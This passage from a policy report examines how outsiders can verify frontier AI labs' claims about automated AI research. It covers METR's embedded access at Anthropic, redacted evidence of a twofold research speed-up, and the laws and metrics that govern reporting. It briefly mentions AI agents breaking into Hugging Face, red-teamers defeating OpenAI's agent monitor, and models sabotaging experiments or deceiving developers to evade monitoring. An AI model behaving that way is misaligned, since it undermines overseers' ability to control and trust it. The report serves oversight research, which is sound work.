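and a method failed only if its whole interval lay below the original model's, which takes a drop of nearly 13 points. The abstract accordingly describes the methods as "largely preserving" general capability. The edition on Anthropic's website, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, leaves out "largely". A larger test could decide which wording is right.

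The trial on the unfinished Claude is the most relevant to self-improvement and the hardest to check, because nobody outside Anthropic can repeat it without that version of the model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The best of more than 50 attempts raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. That attempt used only about 2,400 examples, which the paper contrasts with the 300,000 or more that two published projects used, but not with the number Anthropic used for Opus 4.8. The early version had also already received some training related to alignment.

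An earlier Anthropic project shows why this gap matters. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. In about a week, two people recovered 23% of the performance lost to weak supervision. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The code is public, so outsiders can try to repeat this result. But Anthropic reports that it did not transfer cleanly to models of the size the company sells. An outside team could not have discovered this limitation by rerunning only the public experiment.

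*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reports the result closest to that of the August study. Its agent also reduced failures such as flattery, and its code is also public. The work came out of the same Anthropic fellowship programme, so it adds some evidence that the approach works but is not an independent check.

### Waiting for open models to catch up

Outsiders who lack access to a closed model can wait for an open one of similar ability. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months. If model prices kept falling at a steady rate matching the OECD's figure of nearly 80% over 27 months, a four-month wait would also cut the model fees for a replication by about a fifth (1 − 0.2^(4/27) ≈ 0.21). The cost of renting chips may not fall along with those fees.

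For many scientific questions, a delay of a few months does little harm. If agents can find training methods that reduce deception in small models, they will still be able to next year, and other researchers can correct a mistaken paper later. Oversight is different because someone has to decide whether a particular system should keep running. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, gives a release date of 1 September. An open model that took four months to match Fable 5 would have arrived in October, when customers already had Fable 5.1.

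The delay is longer for models that a laboratory uses internally before release. In August, Anthropic's monitor examined more than a billion decisions by internal agents. At that rate, the agents would make over four billion more during a four-month wait for a comparable open model that outsiders could study. The agents' abilities would also change in that time. If the best models' efficiency at designing experiments kept doubling every three months, as it has on TasteVal, it would rise about 2.5-fold over the four months.

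Delayed replication can still help with oversight. Many failures persist from one generation of models to the next, so when outsiders find a problem in an open model, a laboratory may learn to check for it in the model it is training now. The reproduction of the Hugging Face incident came too late to prevent the break-in, but it gave other developers a way to look for similar behaviour in their own agents. A laboratory that expects outsiders to check its claims within months also has a reason to be careful about them, if the claims are specific and the materials needed to test them survive.

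Researchers cannot always check a claim by waiting for open models to catch up. If an open model matched Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up this winter, that would show the speed-up was possible, but it would not confirm that Mythos Preview achieved it in April. Claims about accelerating progress depend on such dates, so researchers need the old models as well as the new ones to check them. Laboratories could preserve the models, code and settings behind important claims and release them later, when they are less useful to competitors.

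Equally capable models can misbehave in different ways, which is a more basic difficulty for oversight. Chen and colleagues had to use five different models to study ten failures, because a model with plenty of room for improvement on one failure could be unsuitable for studying another. All five were small open models, and there is no reason to expect a large open model and Claude to match more closely. Even if an open model has the same benchmark scores as a laboratory's internal system, testing it can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about whether the internal system deceives its users or evades its monitors. To find out, someone has to test the internal system itself while the laboratory is using it.

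## Who is allowed to check the laboratories, and on what terms

Nobody outside a frontier laboratory can test its internal systems unless the laboratory agrees. In 2026 Anthropic allowed more outside testing than it had before, mostly by the non-profit evaluator METR. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. Anthropic then removed most of the best evidence from the public version. The public now has a better-informed estimate of the rate of improvement than it had in the spring, but still can't check it properly.

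### Levels of access

An outsider's access can range from the model that everyone can buy to a desk in the company's offices.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do with it | Who has had it |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | Test what customers can use | Anyone, including university groups |
| Unreleased model | Look for dangers before customers get the model | METR; the British and American government institutes |
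| The model's written reasoning | Look for signs of why a model acted as it did | METR, at four companies |
| Internal data and staff interviews | Judge how fast the company's research is moving | METR, at Anthropic |
| A place inside the company | Follow events as they happen and ask for further evidence | METR, at Anthropic |

University groups mostly work at the first level. The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, for example, used models that anyone could rent.

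Public figures can also take an outsider some of the way, as with Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard formula puts the gain in their total output at

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times.

But if the new code takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and the gain falls to 4^0.5 = 2 times. Kwa notes that Anthropic's internal data could answer at least part of this question.

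Government institutes have tested unreleased models since 2024. That year the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, both then called AI safety institutes, jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The American body is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards agency, NIST. The companies took part voluntarily, and the tests covered the models' capabilities, not the pace of the companies' research. METR's *Featured Research* lists a partnership with the UK institute and membership of a NIST consortium.

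METR has tested unreleased models too. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release that month.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but developers often show customers only a summary. An evaluator who reads the original reasoning has a better chance of telling a mistake from a deception. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to the original reasoning for a pilot exercise between 16 February and 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), this access covered their most capable internal models. The companies also told METR how they used the models internally.

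METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR published, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. During the same project, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for some weeks to test the software that monitors the company's agents.

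### The May review

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker Anthropic model were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed this argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate.

Much of the argument relied on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents and too few answer options, and was poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR had also found in earlier research that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

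METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially speed up AI research well before it could do all of the work. That speedup alone could make dangerous capabilities arrive sooner.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of what people had learned since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests had shown the model's limits, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field of research. This kind of evidence is available only for models that outsiders can use, so customers could not notice if an unreleased model were transforming Anthropic's research.

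METR's access to the evidence was uneven. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Opus 4.6 for its March review. The February report on automated research only summarised internal tests, monitoring and the survey, though METR had seen some of this material in other projects. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out.

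METR advised Anthropic to improve its surveys and report other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. By November, METR was reporting the kind of acceleration that was missing from the February argument.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. It wanted to know whether progress had sped up, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down soon. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data it could use, which included:

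- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers;
- records of training compute and of how much more efficient training had become;
- staff numbers, and which people Anthropic credited with particular advances;
- the amount of code that staff produced, and spending on agents over time;
- surveys of how much AI had sped up each team, and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously.

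METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on a wide range of topics agreed in advance. The interviews excluded the most sensitive subjects, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to share relevant data. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who, it believes, know more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. They collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. Their help made the project possible, but METR then depended on Anthropic to find and prepare much of the evidence about itself.

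METR's central estimate is that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements about the evidence.

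METR would have found such a large change surprising. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, an uncutnews.ch article that carries a German translation of METR's text, explains that research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and that progress had depended on ever more compute. A marked acceleration would therefore probably need a remarkable increase in something else. But most of the METR staff on the project accepted the doubling after seeing the internal evidence.

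### How METR measured the speed-up

The only part of the case that outsiders can examine in any detail is a trend in benchmark scores. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method behind the index, called item response theory, assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *k* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Fitting all the results together gives a value of *C* for every model, even if the models took different tests. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

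Anthropic looks for a change of pace by plotting capability against time and fitting a line with two straight pieces. The speed-up is the slope of the second piece divided by the slope of the first. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, gives a made-up example in which the index rises by 15 points a year and then by 30, a speed-up of two.

With October 2025 as the dividing date, METR estimated that the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two. The interval covers statistical uncertainty in the trend. METR's broader range of 1.3 to 3 also allows for doubts about what the index measures. Other choices give different results:

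| Estimate | Speed-up | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | Leaves out newer, unreleased models |
| METR's trend | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) | Includes them |
| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private August figures | 1.97 | Uses figures missing from the public August report |
| Toby Ord's reading of the trend | about 1.4 | Treats Claude Mythos as a one-off jump |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3–3) | Also uses interviews and redacted evidence |

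Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's explanation for the difference between 1.7 and 1.9. Anyone with only the public models would have underestimated the change.

METR also tried using other statistical methods and benchmarks, and leaving out particular models. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that almost every version still gave a rate about twice as fast.

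Ord, a philosopher, argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a single jump in ability. Anthropic had earlier calculated that its older models gained about 15.5 points a year. At 1.9 times that rate, models would gain about 29 points a year, and at 1.4 times, about 22. A single jump of seven or eight points could therefore account for most of the disagreement, although its effect on a fitted line depends on when it happened.

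The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Ord's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt the precision of 1.9, but nobody without access to the redacted evidence can tell how much the objection weakens METR's overall judgement.

Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when measured against rival laboratories' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests the company may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals did. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check METR's result. He expected to cast doubt on it but found it convincing.

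The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, so the speed-up may be smaller in less well-defined work. METR also thinks that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speed-up look too large. The index can also miss real gains. METR notes that scores on mathematics tests have barely accelerated, even though AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

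### Why METR thinks AI is the main cause

Anthropic's increased use of training compute over the period cannot by itself explain a speed-up. If compute grows by the same factor every year, an index like this one should rise by roughly the same amount every year. Compute would make the line steeper only if it grew faster than before. METR had the company's training compute figures and is confident that faster growth was not the cause.

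This means that everything else had to improve by more than a factor of two. Suppose half of the old progress came from compute and half from better methods and data. If the compute half continues at its old pace, the other half must triple for the total to double:

0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.

Ord's argument may still be partly right, because compute can grow at a steady average rate but reach the models in large steps. A large step soon after October 2025 would make the line steeper for a while.

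METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and other causes for about 0.2. According to Rodriguez's summary of the reasoning that Anthropic left in the report, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR doubts that they can explain why it lasted. The acceleration also began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

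The interviews fit this explanation. One researcher told METR that the company had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Staff said AI mostly helped people with their research and did not yet make major contributions on its own, although METR saw signs that it soon might.

The timing is suggestive, but other things also changed in late 2025, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large part at first. Because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, outsiders have to treat that figure as METR's judgement.

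METR gave little weight to the Slack polls in which staff put their productivity gain at about 12 times. It called these answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae, because people had put little effort into them and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's. Someone who works 12 times faster on half of their job, and no faster on the rest, finishes the whole job only

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8 times faster.

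If that person then has to wait for chips, the laboratory gains even less. Someone can therefore sincerely report a 12-fold gain in a poll even if the laboratory is moving only twice as fast.

METR also looked for anything that might halt the acceleration, and found no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or better methods would seriously limit progress in the next 12 months. Its view of these limits changed several times as more data arrived, and it is not confident in the result. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of these limits, which economists had struggled to estimate from public data.

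### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and state whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended on the removed material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

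This is a reasonable concern, because if AI has made certain kinds of research much cheaper, a rival would benefit from knowing which ones. But the same argument would justify hiding almost any useful detail about how a laboratory works. Hiding these details also protects Anthropic's business, so outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions were necessary for safety.

METR published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. It also explained that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. This ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem. If all the evidence clearly pointed the same way, a trusted reader's summary would lose little, but here another competent analyst might read the same documents and arrive at a figure of 1.4. METR acknowledges that the public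 has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

### Whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company estimated that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR, which also saw a private version of the report and other internal data, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures.

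The public wording was therefore literally true, but few readers would have guessed how close the figure was to 2. METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, the same day as the larger assessment, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that, from her reading of the evidence, the company seemed to have crossed that threshold.

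On 2 November, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company told them it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before this announcement, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card was about a single model, while the announcement was about the direction of the company's research.

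The answer also depends on whether the whole speed-up counts or only the part due to AI. On METR's central figures, the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level without AI, and AI raised it further to 1.9 times. AI therefore multiplied the pace by about 1.6, which is less than a doubling. At the top of METR's range, AI's contribution would be more than a doubling.

McCandlish had promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. It was to cover the company's speed of progress, its position on the threshold and new safety measures. The filing of 10 November gave its position on the threshold. By early December the company had also announced several measures, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026):

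- It postponed the main training run for its next advanced model from November to January, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment.
- It planned to try waiting 14 days after training an advanced model before using it for research on future models.
- It had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, with more than 100 to follow.

InfoCom mentions no separate analysis of the speed of progress. Such an analysis would be particularly useful if it included some of the data that METR could not publish.

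### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that laboratories should bring in outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

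Anthropic plans three tiers of access, which CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit group that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report on these terms.
- Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them publicly.
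- The third tier combines employee-like access with similar publishing rights, and METR is the only evaluator in it.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

The November assessment began earlier in the year, under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic remove anything non-public. Under the newer terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices, and can require only narrowly defined redactions. If the permitted redactions are as narrow as UA.News describes them, some of the evidence Anthropic removed in November might have stayed in. But Anthropic still regards information about compute and training as commercially sensitive, so METR's first reports as an embedded evaluator will show how much the terms have changed in practice.

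Reuters reported in the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic had become more open during the talks. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had publicly asked developers for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about limits and redactions.

OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement. In October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, tried to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new weaknesses. The access was useful, but it covered one system for a short time and did not give outsiders the continuing view of research that the September pledge suggested.

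### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include independence, which rules out owning shares in the company they assess. METR has a stronger financial safeguard, since donations fund it and it accepts no payment for its risk assessments. No laboratory can therefore threaten to stop paying it. METR does accept free access and tokens from AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, for its evaluations, research and engineering. Because it tests expensive models, it would find these hard to replace.

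Consent matters more than the tokens, because METR can't study unreleased models without their owners' permission. An evaluator could soften a report, without being asked, so that it is invited back. METR's record is somewhat reassuring, since it publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and had much deeper access by October. But this shows only that one company tolerated one critical review. A laboratory that dislikes criticism can invite nobody, and the public would then have no report to compare with Anthropic's.

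Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own reviewers. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists separate sections on selecting external reviewers, on their access, and on redactions, so Anthropic has written the rules for its own review. These rules may be good, but Anthropic has already changed the policy several times and could change it again.

Few organisations can check the laboratories, because most people with experience of frontier training work for them. METR is therefore among the evaluators at almost every level of access, and a mistake in its methods could affect assessments of several companies at once. A second group with the same access might interpret the evidence differently, which would be especially valuable because so much of the evidence is secret.

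Anthropic compared its embedded evaluators to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs rejects the comparison. He argues that banks get teams of inspectors with decades of established procedure, while six people will spend most of their time trying to keep up with internal documents. Anthropic's busiest internal platform had about 30,000 agents at work in August, or about 5,000 for each member of the METR team. The six can choose important questions and examine them closely, but they will miss a good deal of what happens.

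Bank inspectors also have legal authority, while METR works under an agreement with Anthropic. On 30 November, Amodei asked American lawmakers to include evaluators with employee-level access in a set of binding rules. Such a law could stop a laboratory from refusing all outside checks, but it would have to specify who picks the evaluators and what they may publish.

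## Rules, reporting duties and proposals to widen access

Three American states and the European Union have laws on the most capable AI models, and each covers at least part of what a developer does before release. But these laws don't require a laboratory to report how fast its research is moving or how much of that research AI does. They deal mainly with catastrophes, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out unsupervised. If a laboratory doubled the pace of its research and didn't report it, it would probably not break any of these laws.

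### Who has to report what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning. If chips ran at 40% of an H100's peak speed, OpenAI's research chips at the end of 2025 could have performed that many operations in under two days, while Isambard-AI would have needed nearly nine months. Most of the bill's duties apply only to "large" developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

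Illinois substantially modelled its law on California's and on New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because the leading developers operate in all three states.

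| Rule | Who it covers | What they must report | Who sees it | Start | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue over $500 million | Safety framework, risks from internal use, serious incidents within 15 days | The public sees the framework; a state office gets the rest | January 2026 | Covered, but no public report on a model until release |
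| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety framework, serious incidents within 72 hours | The public and a state office | January 2027 | The framework covers them |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | As in California, with incidents due within 72 hours, plus a yearly audit | The public sees the framework and a redacted audit; state officials get the rest | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Covered, as in California |
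| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above about 10²⁵ operations | Risk assessments and serious incidents; signatories of the code also report on each model | Mainly the EU's AI Office | August 2025 | Doubtful if use is purely internal |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Nothing that the law can enforce | – | September 2026 | No binding duty |

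In California and Illinois, a laboratory's safety framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential, and only officials with a specific need can read them.

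A developer has to publish a report on an individual model only when it "deploys" the model, meaning makes it available to a third party. Both legislatures excluded access given mainly for evaluation from that definition, so a laboratory can give outside testers access to an unreleased model without having to publish anything about it.

The EU act is less clear about internal use. Its preamble exempts a developer's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model used to design the next Claude or GPT may or may not be essential to a product, and a laboratory would have an obvious reason to argue that it isn't. The code of practice doesn't settle this, since it is only a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the act.

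The White House accord is weaker still, because a company that ignored it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

### What a laboratory can leave out

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Faster research could make any of these more likely, but is not itself a catastrophic risk under the definition.

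The threshold for reporting an incident is also high. The think tank IFP concluded in August 2026 that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face. In California, loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring can also count, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Illinois copied this definition, so its law presumably wouldn't require disclosure of a similar break-in either.

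The revenue test leaves another gap. A start-up that builds self-improving AI for its own use may have many investors but no sales. Even if it trained a model above the compute threshold, it would not be a "large" developer, so the state would not require it to produce a framework or summaries of internal risks. It would not have to publish a report on the model unless it released it, but it would still have to report critical safety incidents.

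The California Legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier but acknowledged that it might need to cover them later. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI for 35 minutes of computing. It would be difficult to use the ban against Anthropic's August report for understating the company's speed-up, because the wording was literally true and was about the pace of research rather than catastrophic risk.

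In November, as part of its share offering, Anthropic gave investors its clearest notice that it had crossed its own threshold for faster research. The public learned about the company's risks because investors needed to know about them. This is useful, but a private company that isn't selling shares to the public has no similar reason to publish.

Bills in Congress would go further. According to IFP, the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require reports on internal models that have shown, unprompted, "the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The FRONTIER Act, introduced a month later, would require confidential summaries of internal risks and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Of these bills and the state laws, only the AI Incident Reporting Act would make faster AI research reportable in itself.

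### What an Illinois audit would check

The California legislature considered compulsory audits but dropped them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a 2025 draft that would have required yearly audits from 2030. The late start was meant to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) identifies independent verification as the significant addition in Illinois.

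The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor can have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the act, but can insist that the auditor reads them on site and takes no copies.

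The developer picks the auditor, who checks whether the developer has complied with the act. Compliance largely means following the developer's own safety framework, so a laboratory with an undemanding framework can pass. The auditor doesn't have to estimate how fast research is going, which was METR's main question at Anthropic.

The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. It must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. It may redact to protect trade secrets, so it could probably remove the kind of evidence that Anthropic cut from METR's assessment. State officials also have a right only to a redacted version.

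The late start date is another weakness. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the first yearly audit might not be finished by then.

### What regulators would need to know

In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper from October, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting by frontier laboratories or leading hardware vendors on how much of the research is automated, how much compute goes to experiments directed by AI, or how much of the improvement in models comes from ideas generated by AI. METR's November assessment included some of this information for one company, mostly in sections that are not public.

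A regulator who waited for visible signs of an acceleration in AI progress might miss it. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* compares the public to someone standing by a road as one car passes at 200 miles per hour and another at 300, when both look extremely fast. Public benchmarks may not help much either. According to IFP, as of August 2026, Anthropic's own scores showed a recent speed-up in AI progress, but Epoch AI's independent tests did not.

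Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics. Several of them concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap, because agents produce more work to check and a company may employ fewer people to check it. It could also narrow it, since agents leave detailed logs of what they did and other AI tools can read them. These are some of the metrics:

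| Metric | How a company would collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's role in major decisions | Survey staff when they approve a training run or a release | Staff may play down AI's role |
| Researchers' time | Use software to classify what is on their screens | It misses time spent thinking away from the screen |
| Defects in AI's work | Check random samples of code and analysis | Reviewers may overlook mistakes that people rarely make |
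| Subversion incidents | Count attempts to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour | A model that hides well lowers the count |
| Compute by activity | Label every job that runs on the chips | Companies may use different labels |
| Capital share | Compare compute costs with all research spending | A larger training run looks like automation |
| Agents' permissions | List what agents can do without approval | Approval may be a formality |

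Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for four of these: AI's role in major decisions, subversion incidents, compute by activity and capital share. Governments might publish only industry-wide averages, which would protect trade secrets but could hide the very thing a regulator is looking for. Suppose one of five laboratories doubles its pace and the other four don't change. The average is

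(2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 5 = 1.2,

which looks like a modest improvement across the industry. Regulators would need the separate figures even if the public saw only the average.

IFP wants companies to publish much of this information, but advises against a law requiring it. It would limit legal duties to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave. Companies could then choose whether to publish the most useful numbers, and IFP finds that they disclose most of these in a limited way or not at all. A legal duty alone wouldn't be enough. Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate how much it has automated because it fears government intervention, so somebody independent would have to check the figures.

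### How one metric could go wrong

Capital share needs only a company's ordinary accounts:

capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100.

If agents do work that people used to do, a company should spend relatively more on chips and less on salaries, and the percentage should rise.

Outsiders cannot calculate even this figure with certainty. OpenAI's capital share for 2025 is 55% based on its payments to Microsoft for research, but 42% based on Epoch AI's lower estimate of research compute. A regulator with access to the accounts could find out which is more accurate.

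Changes in the figure are harder to interpret. Suppose a laboratory spends $5 billion on research compute and $5 billion on staff and everything else, so its capital share is 50%. The next year it triples its compute spending to pay for a much larger training run and changes nothing else. Its capital share rises to 75% ($15 billion of $20 billion), although its agents do no more of the research than before.

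Chan and colleagues also suggest breaking compute down by activity, to separate compute used to train models from compute used to run agents. This would reveal a large training run, but a laboratory could still automate much of its research without changing either its capital share or the split between activities. For example, a laboratory might use 10% of its research compute to run agents and 90% to run experiments in both January and July. If agents designed a ninth of the experiments in January, measured by compute, and two-thirds in July, they would have taken over the design of most experiments while both metrics stayed the same.

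To catch this, the laboratory would have to record whether people or AI designed each experiment, as well as what kind of job it was. IFP's list includes the ratio of compute used for AI-designed experiments to compute used for human-designed ones, which RAND found nobody reporting systematically. People and agents often design experiments together, so companies would need a common rule for mixed cases, but even a rough ratio would be more informative than the capital share alone.

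### Fewer laboratories or more

The case for keeping frontier AI in a few laboratories is partly a matter of arithmetic. Inspectors can examine five laboratories more thoroughly than fifty. An agreement to slow down needs every participant to trust every other, which means 10 pairs for five laboratories and 1,225 for fifty. More laboratories also give thieves more targets. If each had an independent 5% chance of losing its model weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be

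1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

with five laboratories, and 92% with fifty. The 5% is invented, and small laboratories have less worth stealing, but the direction is right. RAND adds a newer security problem. Research agents have insiders' access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence the systems that come after it.

Having only a few laboratories makes inspection easier, but someone still has to do it. The laboratories currently choose their own reviewers and can remove much of what those reviewers find. Their small number has not stopped them from racing each other either. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. Presumably they did not expect their employers to manage this among themselves.

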